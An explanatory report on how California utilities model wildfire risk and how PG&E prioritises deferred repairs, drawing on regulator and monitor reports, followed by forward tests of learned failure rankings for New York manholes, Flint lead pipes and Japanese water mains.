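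Suppose a season has 98 calm days and two windy ones. A fire costs $1 million on a calm day and $500 million on a windy day. A worn connector has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire on each calm day and a 1 in 100 chance on each windy day. Balloons have a 3 in 10,000 chance every day. Each cause starts about 0.03 fires per season on average. If the planner simulates every ignition as if it happened in windy weather, each cause has an expected loss of about $15 million. But the true expected losses are about $10 million for the connector and $330,000 for balloons.

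Mitchell found signs of this error in the utilities' 2022 plans. Contact by outside objects, including vehicles, balloons and animals, accounted for 39% of Edison's estimated wildfire risk and 47% of San Diego's. The figure was 4% for PG&E, which counted only events on days with official fire-weather warnings. Major utility fires seldom start from such contacts, so PG&E's method looks more accurate. The difference matters because equipment that protects against animal contact doesn't stop trees from falling on lines. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance also complained in a filing that PG&E's company-wide model had predicted a significant contribution from animals and other outside contacts.

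Part of the problem was that the ignition models used seasonal or annual weather summaries. In PG&E's 2021 vegetation model, average wind speed had an importance of only 0.9%. A single afternoon of high wind can break a line without changing the seasonal average much. E3 likewise concluded that the model could not account for "short but intense events". Version 4 added wind direction to the vegetation models and dry, windy conditions to the consequence model. But PG&E still multiplies a whole-season probability by an expected consequence, so its risk estimate may miss some of the link between the two.

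### Expected value as the rule, tail value as an option

The California Public Utilities Commission requires utilities to use expected value to calculate the consequences of a risk event. They can submit a tail-value analysis in addition to the expected-value one, but not instead of it. Energy Safety, the state's wildfire regulator, asks them to follow the same framework in their wildfire plans. With expected value, circuits with very different worst cases can get the same score, as the earlier two-circuit example showed.

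Version 3 of PG&E's model relied even more on averages. According to Mitchell, PG&E sorted fires into destructive and non-destructive groups and gave each its average historical cost. A location's consequence score then depended on how often its weather matched each group. Two places with the same share of dangerous days would score the same, even if a fire from one could reach a city and a fire from the other only a few farms. In its review, E3 warned that the average "could overlook areas with potentially very high risk or prioritize them lower".

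E3 acknowledged that a single number makes priorities clearer. It suggested giving experts the probability of a destructive fire and the range of possible costs alongside the average, so they could reconsider a location with a moderate score.

San Diego Gas & Electric told the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board that adding more extreme scenarios would probably change its expected values very little. That depends on how extreme the new scenarios are. If the company weights its 125 days equally, one more day would have to cause nearly 14 times the average loss to raise the average by 10%. A simulation that stops early may not be able to produce such a loss, but in the power-law example the largest fire is about 70 times the average.

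Edison uses the largest simulated loss at each location instead of the average. For some decisions, it also leaves out probability and sorts areas by how bad a fire could be, and it prefers to bury lines in the worst areas. It argues that the chance of ignition changes as equipment ages, and that some possible fires are so bad that prevention makes sense whatever their probability. Mitchell objects that regulators, not a company with an interest in the outcome, should decide how much risk is acceptable. The white paper also calls Edison's criteria unclear and somewhat arbitrary, and warns that the cost could burden poor customers the most.

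### The Advisory Board's paper and Technosylva's objections

After the Palisades and Eaton fires killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 structures in January 2025, Energy Safety asked the Board whether the utilities' models adequately covered such conditions. The Board addressed the question in a final staff draft dated May 2026. It examined how the three large utilities model the consequences of wildfires but not the likelihood of ignition, so its findings do not settle the problem of ignitions caused by wind.

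The Board had no recommendations for the models that help utilities decide when to shut off power. These models use current observations and short-term forecasts, and experts can correct them as conditions change. The Board was more concerned about planning models, whose risk values utilities use to rank circuits and to compare a project's benefits with its cost.

A model that doubles every circuit's risk makes every project look twice as valuable. The Board recommended caution with absolute risk values, which utilities had reported to as many as 15 decimal places. Even with updated vegetation data, the predicted speed of fire spread had an average error of 37%, and PG&E reported a "poor correlation" between simulated and actual destruction of buildings.

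Technosylva submitted the only public comments on an earlier draft of the Board's paper. It argued that its models captured wind-driven fires particularly well, citing an evaluation of more than 5,000 fires and a 2023 study. The Board replied that the study's threshold for high wind was 18.6 miles per hour, far below the wind speeds in Los Angeles. Technosylva also described a planned 2026 release that would estimate ember risk from wind speed, fuel moisture and vegetation height. The Board added this description to the paper.

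The company also denied that its system missed rare extremes, saying it ran many simulations based on extreme weather days. The Board replied that repeatedly sampling past weather cannot represent conditions outside the record. Technosylva acknowledged in its comments that its simulations currently used historical weather and covered 8 or 24 hours.

The last dispute was over accuracy. Technosylva cited a proposal that a 35% error in the speed of spread is reasonable. The Board accepted that this standard might suit live operations, but said planning models should be judged mainly by the area a fire covers, because that determines which buildings and people it reaches. In its reply on spread speed, Technosylva also did not address the poor match with actual building losses. The Board clarified some wording but made no substantive changes.

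It made four recommendations to Energy Safety:

1. Fully implement the Board's 2025 recommendations on risk modelling.
2. Be cautious about basing decisions on absolute values of modelled risk.
3. Require utilities to compare circuit rankings by expected value with rankings by maximum or tail value.
4. Require utilities to test and report on alternatives or supplements to fire-spread models, including under realistic extreme conditions.

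### Would the order of circuits change?

The Board could not determine whether more extreme inputs would change which circuits come first, and the third recommendation addresses this question. The order would stay the same if the inputs raised every circuit's score by about the same proportion, but it would change if they raised some scores much more than others.

Mitchell's main reason to expect the ranking to change is that fires start at different distances from towns. A fire that starts beside a town can do most of its damage within eight hours, while one that starts in remote hills may take longer to reach a town. Suppose two segments are equally likely to start a fire, and a planner simulates 100 weather days for each. A fire from the near segment always destroys 50 homes within eight hours. A fire from the remote segment destroys 10 homes within eight hours, but on the five windiest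 days it reaches a town after that and destroys 1,000 homes in total.

| Simulation and measure | Near segment, homes lost | Remote segment, homes lost | Segment that goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, average | 50 | 10 | Near |
| 24 hours, average | 50 | about 60 | Remote |
| 24 hours, worst 5% of days | 50 | 1,000 | Remote |
| 24 hours without those windy days, average | 50 | 10 | Near |
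| 24 hours without those windy days, worst 5% | 50 | 10 | Near |

Ranking by tail value can't raise the remote segment's priority if the simulations leave out the dangerous weather. The Board's proposed comparison could therefore show no difference between the two rankings only because both came from the same incomplete set of fires.

PG&E's real models offer suggestive evidence of how leaving out extremes affects the ranking. In an early model that used eight-hour simulations, the high-risk circuits near Sacramento clustered around towns. Version 3, which no longer relied directly on simulated fire size, placed more of the highest consequence scores in remote areas. Version 4 then lowered the relative risk of the western Sierra and raised that of the coastal mountains. But PG&E changed many inputs each time, and it attributed much of the flattening in version 4's consequence scores to new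 adjustments for evacuation and firefighting, so the effect of longer simulations remains unclear.

Edison made a more direct comparison in July 2023, using maps of simulated consequences after 8 and 24 hours. It said the maps did not effectively differ, because most fires stop growing when they meet physical boundaries such as built-up areas. Losses were higher after 24 hours but in broadly the same places, with a slight shift towards rural areas. Mitchell replied that an eight-hour simulation might neglect exactly the places where the maps differed. In one of Edison's own examples, moving the ignition point slightly farther from town would have kept the fire from reaching any houses in the first eight hours.

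Similar-looking maps are weak evidence either way, because a few segments can move far down the list without changing the overall pattern. A better test would keep the ignition estimates fixed, change only the weather and the length of the simulations, and count how many segments enter or leave the group the utility can afford to work on.

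## A utility's repair backlog: what an independent monitor found

PG&E's backlog offers some evidence of what happens to repairs that keep waiting, which counting the circuit segments that move up or down a list does not show. Outside consultants have monitored the company since January 2022, under an arrangement that the California Public Utilities Commission approved after PG&E's bankruptcy, and they publish their observations twice a year. The October 2025 and May 2026 editions of Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* are the most useful on deferred work.

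The consultants inspected hundreds of structures themselves, but they took most of their other figures from PG&E without checking them independently. Their role does not include ranking risks or recommending fixes.

### Tags, deadlines and bundles

Every corrective tag at PG&E has a letter that sets its deadline. Inspectors, rather than the wildfire model, choose the letter using a manual of examples and photographs, and a review team can change it.

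| Tag | Usual deadline on power lines | Tags from drone inspections in high-fire-threat districts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 day | 621 |
| X | 7 days | 2,134 |
| B | 3 to 6 months | 3,360 |
| E | 1 year, or longer for some transmission defects | 59,549 |
| F | Longest; matches the state's Level 3 on transmission lines | 469 |

PG&E added the X tag in March 2024 so that crews would not have to drop other work for every urgent defect. An X tag still open after seven days becomes an A tag, according to an earlier edition of Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (May 2025). PG&E completed 7,230 X tags in 2024, in under four days on average, and none of the equipment failed before it was repaired. PG&E does not automatically upgrade overdue E tags, but it checks from time to time whether the defects have got worse.

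Nine in ten tags in the table are E tags. At the end of 2025, about 202,500 of them were open in the high-fire-threat districts, so PG&E needs a way to choose among jobs with the same letter. It ranks them by "risk-spend efficiency", the risk removed per dollar spent, and groups nearby repairs so that crews can do several during one power cut. PG&E aims to clear the backlog in these districts by 2029.

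The largest groups, called mega bundles, can cover every open tag on a circuit. Planners screen circuits by risk per dollar, then hire contractors for the whole job. Their planning software uses estimates from several risk models, including wildfire models, so a learned score can affect which circuits come first. Because planners choose circuits rather than single defects, a minor F tag on a chosen circuit can be completed before a more serious E tag on a circuit that just missed the cutoff.

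Bundling saves money. In 2024, replacing a pole cost about $23,000 inside a bundle and $30,000 outside one. If each replacement removes $60,000 of expected loss, the bundled job removes $2.61 of expected loss per dollar spent and the isolated job $2.00, so an isolated pole would need about 30% more risk to rank equally. That is reasonable if the aim is to remove as much risk as the budget allows, but a dangerous pole with sound neighbours can rank below a less risky pole in a bundle.

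For 2025, planners started with 19,860 tags on 21 circuits and dropped 2,969, mainly because there were too few tags per mile. All the dropped tags had low priorities, and more than half were for pole replacements. PG&E said its routine maintenance programme would handle them. The bundle for one large project also left out six tags because they were B tags on a separate catch-up plan when planners set the project's scope. Inspectors later downgraded them to E. These six jobs seem to be a small example of work being deferred without anyone deciding that it should wait, although the monitor did not report how long they waited.

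### Failures while a tag was open

Filsinger Energy Partners reported that between 2022 and September 2025, PG&E issued 600 A tags for failed overhead equipment on structures that already had an open B tag. PG&E also issued more than 2,000 A tags on such structures for reasons other than failure, such as inspection findings.

The 600 cases match failures to tags by structure rather than by defect, so a pole with a B tag for a cracked crossarm would count if its transformer failed. More than 10,000 B tags were open in the high-fire-threat districts in July 2024, almost 40% of them overdue. If about that many had been open throughout the period, 600 failures would be roughly 1.6 a year for every 100 tags. There is no rate for similar structures without B tags to compare this with, so it is unclear how many of the failures the unrepaired defects caused.

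Fires can be linked more closely to open tags, because PG&E investigates their causes. PG&E counted 29 ignitions from 2020 to July 2025 in which an open tag was connected to the suspected cause, and 20 of those tags were overdue. The number of these ignitions rose from one in 2020 to seven in 2024 and ten in the first seven months of 2025.

Seven is under 1% of the 1,011 fires that PG&E equipment started in 2024. But PG&E investigates only some ignitions in detail, mostly in places with high fire danger. Six of the 70 detailed investigations that the monitor reviewed for its October 2025 and May 2026 reports, or about 9%, involved a related open tag.

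In one of those six cases, a drone inspection in April 2021 found that an electrical arc had damaged an insulator on a transmission line. PG&E gave it an E tag, due in April 2022, but did not schedule the repair. In November 2022 a reassessment concluded that the work could wait another year. PG&E then aligned its deadlines with the state's rule, which allows up to three years for some defects outside the high-fire-threat districts, and reviewers moved the due date to April 2024. In October 2024 the insulator arced to a nearby guy wire, which electrified a metal fence and started a fire along it. PG&E's investigation noted that repairing the insulator by any of those dates might have prevented the fire.

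The guy wire should have had an insulating rod. PG&E had written a tag for the missing rod in 2021, and that tag was also still open. Each defect may have looked tolerable alone, but the fire would not have started without both. Scoring tags one at a time can miss such a pair, much as the combined effect of three valves was missed in the nuclear example.

Another case involved a clamp that a crew had installed incorrectly. Its E tag dated from June 2021 and was due a year later. Reassessments in 2022, 2023 and 2024 found no change in the clamp's condition, so nobody recommended a higher priority, even though the original fault was still there. The tag was still open when the clamp started a fire in 2025.

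PG&E's internal reviewers had already found that assessors contradicted one another in these reassessments, and that several thousand tags from 2019 and 2020 were not reassessed until 2021 or 2022. In 2024, PG&E replaced the reassessment programme with fuller pole inspections for distribution lines, but kept it for transmission lines.

Neither fire gives evidence of a wrong model score. People set the priorities, reviewed them and let the jobs wait.

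### Re-inspecting 400 structures

For the May 2026 report, the monitor, Filsinger Energy Partners, also went to look at 400 structures with old, open E tags. About 70% of the structures had tags for poles. The monitor referred 19 structures to PG&E because they appeared to need a higher priority. PG&E escalated five, four to priority X and one to priority B. All five had first received tags between 2019 and 2021. For the other 14, PG&E said only that the work was still listed.

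| Year of original tag | Open E tags in high-fire-threat districts | Structures reviewed | Referred to PG&E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 or earlier | 1,886 | 3 | 0 |
| 2019 | 15,462 | 62 | 8 |
| 2020 | 6,301 | 32 | 1 |
| 2021 | 10,744 | 42 | 6 |
| 2022 | 16,237 | 78 | 3 |
| 2023 | 36,707 | 106 | 1 |
| 2024–2025 | 115,166 | 27 | 0 |

It is tempting to scale this up. Five out of 400 is 1.25%, and 1.25% of 202,500 open tags would be about 2,500 urgent defects with the wrong letter. But the monitor deliberately chose mostly old tags. Tags from 2024 and 2025 make up 57% of the backlog but only 8% of the structures in the yearly counts. (Those counts add up to 350, and the monitor does not explain the missing 50.)

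A fairer calculation uses only the years in which PG&E escalated something, 2019 to 2021. PG&E escalated five of the 136 structures from those years, or 3.7%. At that rate, it would escalate about 1,200 of the 32,500 open tags from the same period. With only five cases, the statistical range is roughly 400 to 2,700. These figures assume that the monitor picked structures at random within each year, which it does not say it did, and that each structure counts as one tag.

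The newest tags are the hardest to judge. The sample of 27 structures produced no referrals, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, or some 12,000 tags. The real number is probably far lower, though the sample is too small to show that.

The monitor added recent tags to find out whether the old defects had worsened with time or had the wrong priority from the start. None of the 27 recent tags needed referral. The chance of that would be only about 2% if they were as likely to need it as tags from 2019, which suggests that the defects worsened with time. But the referral rate doesn't rise steadily with age. PG&E also expanded the section on pole condition in its inspectors' manual from about 20 pages in 2022 to more than 55 in 2024, so inspectors may have classified poles less accurately in 2019.

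PG&E's figures show that it carried out 64,900 inspections in 2024 under the programme that replaced the reassessments. Filsinger Energy Partners reported that 1–2% of open tags moved to a higher priority. About 7% of the inspections led PG&E to cancel a tag, often because a drone showed less damage than an inspector had seen from the ground. Re-inspection can therefore shorten the backlog as well as find urgent jobs.

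Cancelling repair tags has its own risk. In 2025 PG&E reviewed 268,702 distribution tags and cancelled 37,309. The monitor examined 33 of the higher-priority cancellations and found no fault with 30. One of the other three was a pole replacement that PG&E had cancelled as already done. After the monitor asked for proof, a crew found the pole still in poor condition, and PG&E reopened the tag.

### The fuses that moved from B to E

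Some of PG&E's older fuses contain a liquid that puts out the electrical arc when the fuse blows. If the liquid runs low, the fuse is more likely to start a fire. PG&E stopped installing these fuses in 2006 but does not know how many remain or where they are, because its maps do not show them.

PG&E used to have about 100 open tags at any time for fuses with low or missing liquid. Inspectors then began using drones to view fuses from above, and wrote about 6,800 new B tags in 2023 and 2024. PG&E said the surge could make crews defer riskier repairs to replace fuses. From 2021 to mid-2024, it had recorded three ignitions from liquid-filled fuses and 50 from other kinds. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many liquid-filled fuses there are.

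In August 2024 PG&E changed the priority for fuses with low liquid in high-fire-threat districts from B to E, and let staff reclassify open B tags. A company risk committee had concluded that waiting was about as risky as replacing the fuse. Replacement often means changing the fuse's holder, and then the crossarm and pole, which introduces other risks. That argument resembles the airlines' discovery that some overhauls introduced new faults.

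The committee also ordered a cheaper precaution, clearing vegetation within ten feet of the poles. In late 2024, crews cleared around about 2,200 poles, starting with those where a fire would do the most damage. These were about half of the affected locations but accounted for 79% of the modelled consequence. Crews were to clear the rest before the 2025 fire season. Here a risk ranking helped PG&E reduce the danger from jobs it had openly decided to defer.

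The evidence for the new deadline was weak. PG&E had no data on how fast the liquid leaks or how little can safely remain, and the former manufacturer could not supply any. PG&E sent fuses to an outside laboratory, but in May 2026 the monitor was still awaiting the results that would determine the final guidance.

In 2025 a liquid-filled fuse failed and started a fire 12 days after an inspection had found its liquid low. The fuse had an E tag. A fuse in this condition can fail long before the deadline set by either that tag or the old B tag, which would have allowed 90 days. The incident therefore doesn't show that the change of priority caused the fire.

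The change also makes the backlog figures harder to interpret. When PG&E changed the rule, it had just over 10,000 open B tags in the high-fire-threat districts, and about 4,400 of the fuse locations still had open B tags. Reclassification could have cut the B-tag backlog in those districts by up to two-fifths without any repairs.

### Relays, batteries and the planning software

A protective relay detects a fault and signals a circuit breaker to cut the power. PG&E has 29,821 protective relays, and 6,744 (23%) are past their useful life. PG&E expects that share to reach 37% by 2030 if it replaces no more relays. Recorded relay failures rose from 78 in 2016 to 188 in 2024, although Filsinger Energy Partners did not adjust these counts for any change in the number of relays.

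About 90% of the failures were in microprocessor relays, which make up 79% of all the relays. These relays can usually check themselves and raise an alarm. An older electromechanical relay may give no sign that it has stuck until someone tests it or a fault occurs, so the count may miss some failures.

That makes the time between tests important. An industry standard suggests testing electromechanical and solid-state relays every 24 months, or every 6 to 60 months depending on their condition and importance. Filsinger Energy Partners estimated from interviews that PG&E tests them every 96 to 108 months. As with the relief valve, a failure that only a test can reveal goes undetected for half the interval on average, which is four years or more at PG&E and one year under a 24-month schedule.

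PG&E ranks its relays using a health score and the likely consequences of failure. Its specialists put 66 relays in the top group and estimated that replacing them would cost $200 million, but they had secured only about $60 million for 2026. The ranking identified urgent work, but the budget didn't cover most of it. Replacing every relay that is past its useful life, or will be within five years, would cost about $2.8 billion and take 47 years at $60 million a year.

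Relay work also competes with other work that PG&E increasingly plans with software. The company's Integrated Grid Plan combines data from more than 60 sources with five risk models, then searches for the best set of projects. PG&E expected that in 2026 it would start covering about 65% of the electrical capital work that can be planned ahead, or some $5 billion of spending from 2027. In October 2025 the software did not yet include relays, though its managers expected to add them.

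Adding them may not be enough. The software works within *constraints*, conditions that every plan must meet, such as a yearly spending limit. PG&E was working to add its 2026 and 2027 targets for average outage minutes per customer as another constraint. The software had no constraint requiring a minimum number of replacements for old equipment because, PG&E said, age already has a strong influence in the learned risk models. A relay that has silently failed causes no outage minutes until there is a fault. If the models also underestimate its risk, neither the outage target nor its age will move it up the list.

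Filsinger Energy Partners reported that in July 2025 PG&E's internal reviewers found gaps in how the company's risk models cover batteries, protective relays and other critical items that it classes as minor equipment. PG&E's capital planning let minor equipment run until it failed, and the reviewers said this might not reflect how critical the equipment is. The company also had no complete register of its substation equipment and could not reliably tell critical items from the rest.

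Substation batteries keep relays and breakers working when the normal supply fails. In its 2024 spending report, PG&E listed about $43,000 for replacing batteries before they failed, compared with roughly $6.9 million in its approved budget. PG&E said it had rescheduled the replacements to support higher-priority substation work. It spent $356.9 million on emergency substation replacements in 2023 and 2024, about twice the approved $175.5 million. California's grid operator had raised concerns about battery maintenance in its reviews since 2014.

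The monitor visited seven substations in the San Francisco Bay Area and found their batteries working and generally in good condition. On average, PG&E's substation batteries are 10 or 11 years old, and those that fail do so at about 17. But between a tenth and a fifth have passed that age, and many customers can depend on a single substation. A fire at one in San Francisco in 2025 affected about 130,000 customers.

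### Models, money and missing records

None of these cases shows equipment that failed after its repair was delayed because a learned model scored the job too low. The gap in the risk models for relays and batteries comes closest, but those models left equipment out or covered it poorly, which is a different problem from underrating rare failures after learning mostly from frequent ones. The monitor did not trace any particular failure to that gap.

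Funding explains more of the recorded delay. On February 6, 2026, PG&E had 872 substation tags open past their regulatory deadline, and by mid-April it had closed only 112 of them. It acknowledged that its 2025 maintenance funding had been too low for the work. The internal reviewers found that wildfire, capacity and grid-connection projects had taken precedence over replacing old substation equipment. Wildfire models may have strengthened the case for some of that spending, but managers decided how to divide the budget.

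In the Bay Area, the reviewers linked understaffing to poor-quality maintenance and missed requirements. The area also had the highest voluntary turnover in PG&E's territory.

Missing records can sometimes raise a job's priority. When PG&E's transmission model lacks an item's age, it uses the age of the oldest equipment on the same circuit segment, which tends to raise the score. Version 2.1 of the model also treats open repair tags as a sign of poor condition, so an unrepaired defect can now raise a structure's estimated risk. But no such default can raise the priority of a liquid-filled fuse that is missing from the map.

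### Fewer fires, more failed poles

PG&E's results improved while much of this work waited. It had no past-due B tags at the end of 2025, and it completed 81% of B tags on time that year, up from 48% in 2024. Reclassifying the fuses probably helped, but a special team also resolved nearly 3,000 overdue tags. When the monitor visited 160 open B tags for its May 2026 report, it found none that needed immediate attention.

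PG&E equipment started 1,382 fires in 2021 and 879 in 2025. None of the 2025 fires exceeded 100 acres, according to the monitor's summary, although its detailed table covers only the high-fire-threat districts. In 2024, a single fire burned 19,195 acres. One year without a large fire is weak evidence about a risk that depends on a few extreme events.

The improvement also does not show that the deferred repairs were harmless. PG&E credits its fast-trip programmes with preventing about 65% of ignitions in dangerous conditions. These programmes can stop a broken part from starting a fire, but they do not make the part less likely to break, and they depend on protective equipment working when it is needed.

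Outages from failed distribution poles rose from 823 in 2020 to 2,903 in 2025, while ignitions from pole failures fell from 80 in 2018 to six in 2025. In May 2026, the monitor was still investigating why the two trends differed.

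## Pipes and cables: forward tests and audits of risk rankings

The monitor's reports show how long PG&E's repairs waited, but not how well a learned ranking would have ordered them. A *forward test* comes closer to showing that. Someone ranks the equipment, waits, and then checks where the equipment that failed stood on the list. Learned models have done well in several such tests on cables and pipes. In most of these tests, though, researchers counted leaks or outages, and a good result on those is weak evidence that a model can predict an explosion or a burst trunk main. The strongest evidence for learned ranking comes from New York, where researchers counted fires and explosions.

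### New York's manholes

Con Edison, New York's power company, runs low-voltage cables under the streets and reaches them through manholes. When a cable's insulation breaks down, the manhole can smoke, catch fire or explode. In 2004 the company began working with Columbia University to find out whether its old records could predict failures. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues (2012) describe the resulting models in *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*.

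The researchers first had to work out which past events were serious. Their main records were trouble tickets, shorthand notes in which dispatchers wrote "service box" at least 38 different ways. Each ticket had a code for the type of trouble, but the codes for fires, explosions and smoke did not match experts' judgement of how serious an event was. The team therefore classified tickets by their text, using signs such as the length of the note and whether it listed cable sizes, which suggested a crew had replaced a cable.

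The team also lengthened the forecast period, ranking manholes by their risk of a serious event within a year. Con Edison's experts had expected forecasts of about 60 days to be useful, but insulation can take months or years to break down. The model included flickering lights and burnouts as possible warning signs.

The ranking method, called the P-Norm Push, concentrates on the top of the list. For each manhole without a serious event, let *h* be the number of manholes with serious events that rank below it. Training looks for scores that minimize a smoothed version of

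sum of h^p over all manholes without serious events.

If *p* is 4, one harmless manhole ranked above ten dangerous ones adds as much to the penalty as 10,000 harmless manholes each ranked above one. This suits a company that can treat only the top of the list. But moving a dangerous manhole from the bottom of the list to the middle reduces the penalty only a little, so the method does less to keep dangerous manholes from ranking very low.

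For a blind test, the team ranked all 27,212 manholes in the Bronx without using data from 2009, then compared the list with that year's events. Eighteen manholes had a serious event, and eight of them were in the top 10% of the list. A random order would have put about two there, and the chance of it putting at least eight there is about 1 in 6,000.

The next 10% of the list contained only two more, no better than chance. The other eight manholes were in the bottom 80%, so a programme that treated only the top fifth would have missed them. Still, the ranking separated high from low risk. About 1 in 340 manholes in the top tenth had a serious event, compared with 1 in 2,700 in the bottom 80%. Because there were only 18 events, the share of serious events that such a model would find in its top tenth over many years could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 69%.

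The researchers caught two problems that show why it matters to test on later events. Con Edison often replaced cables and added neutral (ground) cables after a serious event, so a high share of neutral cables in a recent snapshot of the network was a sign of a past event, not necessarily a future one. In other data, timing errors made some consequences of a failure appear to come before it, and the models made perfect predictions by relying on them.

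The same team ranked *feeders*, the high-voltage cables that supply the street network. By 2008, more than 60% of feeder failures were in the 15% of feeders that the model ranked worst, and fewer than 1% were in the best 25%. But feeders fail almost daily in New York, and because other feeders take over, customers seldom lose power. The team had more trouble estimating the time between failures for feeders that rarely failed. Rudin and colleagues concluded that an algorithm cannot accurately predict how often very rare events happen.

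The company could use the rankings to schedule both inspections and repairs. *On Combining Machine Learning with Decision Making* (2011) mentions a separate programme for extensive repairs that had gone onto a waiting list after an inspection. *Reactive point processes* (2015), which tested a later model on serious events across about 53,000 manholes, found that the effect of a past event on a manhole's risk wears off with time. A manhole with an old fault could therefore fall down the list. But the same paper reports that Con Edison's policy was to give every manhole a targeted inspection every five years, so a low rank did not postpone inspection indefinitely.

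### Flint's lead pipes

In Flint, Michigan, a change of contractor produced something close to an experiment. After the city switched its water source in 2014, the new water corroded the service lines that connect houses to the mains, and lead got into the tap water. The city set out to replace the hazardous lines but did not know where they were.

In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) built a model that estimates each home's chance of having a hazardous line. Its most useful inputs were the home's age, value and location. It also used the city's unreliable pipe records. The first large batch of digs was a biased sample because officials had picked homes where they expected lead, and 165 of the first 171 had it. The researchers therefore asked the city to check other homes with a hydrovac, a truck that digs a small hole with water and suction for as little as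 $250. They chose some of these homes to represent the whole city, one way to reduce the selective-labels problem. On homes held back from training, the model had an average AUC of 0.94.

By the end of September 2017, about 81% of the homes that crews had visited for a replacement needed one. In a simulation using the same homes, the researchers' method raised this *hit rate* to 98%. They acknowledged that politics and logistics had limited the model's influence on which lines the city replaced, so the 81% can't be attributed entirely to the model.

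In 2018 the engineering firm AECOM took over and set the predictions aside. The mayor also wanted work in every ward and at every house on selected blocks, and AECOM's project manager said residents would not trust a computer model to tell them that their pipes were safe. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that crews explored 10,531 properties by mid-December and found lead pipes to replace at 1,567, a hit rate of 15%. Through 2017 the figure had been 70%. (That figure covers all inspected homes, which probably explains why it is lower than 81%.)

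Part of the fall was unavoidable because crews had already worked through many of the areas with the most lead. But the ward figures for January to August show that there were still many homes where crews were likely to find it. Crews found lead pipes at 156 of the 163 homes where they dug in the Fifth Ward, but at only 46 of the 1,220 homes they investigated in the Second Ward.

AECOM did not follow the ranking, so its crews dug at hundreds of homes near the bottom. Planners who trust a model seldom do this, so they rarely learn whether its low scores are right. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) compares the 2018 results with predictions based on earlier data. In the five precincts where crews dug most, the model's predictions imply about 300 hazardous lines in 1,565 excavations, but crews found about 130. In three of the precincts with the highest predictions,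 the model predicted 63 hazardous lines in only 74 excavations, and crews found about 73. The predicted probabilities were therefore too high near the bottom of the ranking and too low near the top, but the order was broadly right.

Fruitless digs were expensive. Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a line and $3,000 for a dig that did not lead to a replacement. If *r* is the hit rate, the cost of each replacement is

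$5,000 + $3,000 × (1/r − 1).

At a hit rate of 80%, that comes to $5,750. At 15%, it is $22,000.

After a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, the city had to go back to the model. Webb and colleagues report that the hit rate in 2019 returned almost to its earlier level. Because the rate fell when the city dropped the model and recovered when the city resumed using it, this is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. The researchers had an interest in the outcome, since their work led to the company BlueConduit, but the excavation records are public.

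In Flint, therefore, ignoring a learned ranking delayed the replacement of dangerous pipes. Finding lead pipes was also easier than predicting a rare failure. According to the University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out*, an article about the company, about 40% of the city's service lines were lead, so the model had thousands of examples. A lead pipe also stays lead until somebody replaces it, and one dig shows whether the prediction was right. Finding a relief valve in working order does not show that its estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of failure was correct.

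### Water mains tested on leaks

Tests on water mains have produced even higher scores. Water Online's *76% Of New Leaks Fell In The Top 10% Of Pipe Segments* describes one in Nishinomiya, Japan. A model trained on fewer than 700 recorded breaks ranked nearly 69,000 pipe segments averaging 18.6 metres in length. Over almost two years, the waterworks recorded 142 new leaks, and 76% of them were in the top tenth of the ranking. The article comes from Fracta, the company that sells the model, and the only published study behind it seems to be Fracta's own case study.

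Fracta Japan's slide presentation *AI管路劣化診断、将来給水人口予測サービスについて* (2026), on the website of Japan's infrastructure ministry, describes a similar test in more detail. The model learned from 2,236 leaks that occurred before April 2023 in a place the company calls "F City", and ranked 135,176 pipe segments. In the year from April 2024, the city had 135 leaks, of which 82 were in the top 3% of segments and 122 were in the top 10%.

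Fracta reports an older, weaker result in The Water Network's *Interview with Takashi Kato*. At a utility with 3,395 miles of pipe, the 5% of pipes ranked worst had 26.2% of the breaks. The test used past breaks withheld from the model, not later ones.

| Test | Events counted | Number of events | Part of the list | Share of events there | Compared with a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx manholes | Fires, explosions and serious smoke | 18 | Top 10% | 44% | 4.4 times |
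| New York feeders | Feeder failures | Several hundred or more a year | Top 15% | Over 60% | Over 4 times |
| Nishinomiya | Leaks | 142 | Top 10% | 76% | 7.6 times |
| F City | Leaks | 135 | Top 10% | 90% | 9 times |
| Large utility | Past breaks | Not stated | Top 5% | 26% | 5.2 times |

The last column does not show which model is best, because cities differ in how concentrated their bad pipe is. A ranking is easier to get right where most leaks come from a few old, badly corroded stretches.

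A high score on leaks is also very weak evidence of how well a model predicts the rare burst of a large main. In Nishinomiya, about 34 of the 142 leaks were outside the top tenth of the model's list. If two of those 34 were on trunk mains, the model could have ranked both at the bottom and still scored 76%. Neither Fracta's public summary nor the slides on F City separate leaks by pipe size.

The two results may well differ. Large mains usually break less often per kilometre than small ones, so a model trained on leaks will tend to give them lower scores. Those scores may be correct for leaks, but they become dangerous if planners use them as a measure of risk.

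WaterWorld's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Influence Water Infrastructure* explains that Fracta accounts for damage by multiplying the likelihood of failure by its consequence in dollars. But a test that counts leaks checks only the likelihood.

Some cities may not multiply the probability of failure by its consequences. Koriyama City's *ＡＩを活用した水道管路の劣化予測診断結果概要*, a summary of an AI assessment of the city's water pipes, covers 1,822 km of pipe, from the mains that carry water into the system to local distribution pipes. The assessment rates the probability of leaking on the same scale for all of them, and the city plans to consider this leak risk when deciding which pipes to renew first. As with the two power circuits, ordering the work by that score alone could put a small, leaky pipe ahead of a trunk main with a higher expected risk. Koriyama may correct for this elsewhere in its planning.

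Shortening a renewal list raises a similar problem. In Aizuwakamatsu, Japan's national guideline method marked 400 km of pipe for renewal, half the network. Water Online's *From 400 Km Of Priority Pipe To 55 Km*, also from Fracta, reports that a new ranking cut the list to 55 km. The shorter list is more useful because no city could renew half its network at once. But the article gives no figures on serious bursts, so it is unclear whether the 345 km that lost priority includes any mains whose failure would have severe consequences.

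Testing large mains separately would answer the question, but slowly. If three trunk mains burst, the chance that all three would be in the top tenth of the list by luck is 1 in 1,000. But even if all three were there, the top tenth might include as few as 29% of such bursts in the long run. Most cities would have to pool their records with other cities to learn more.

### Audits of gas pipeline rankings

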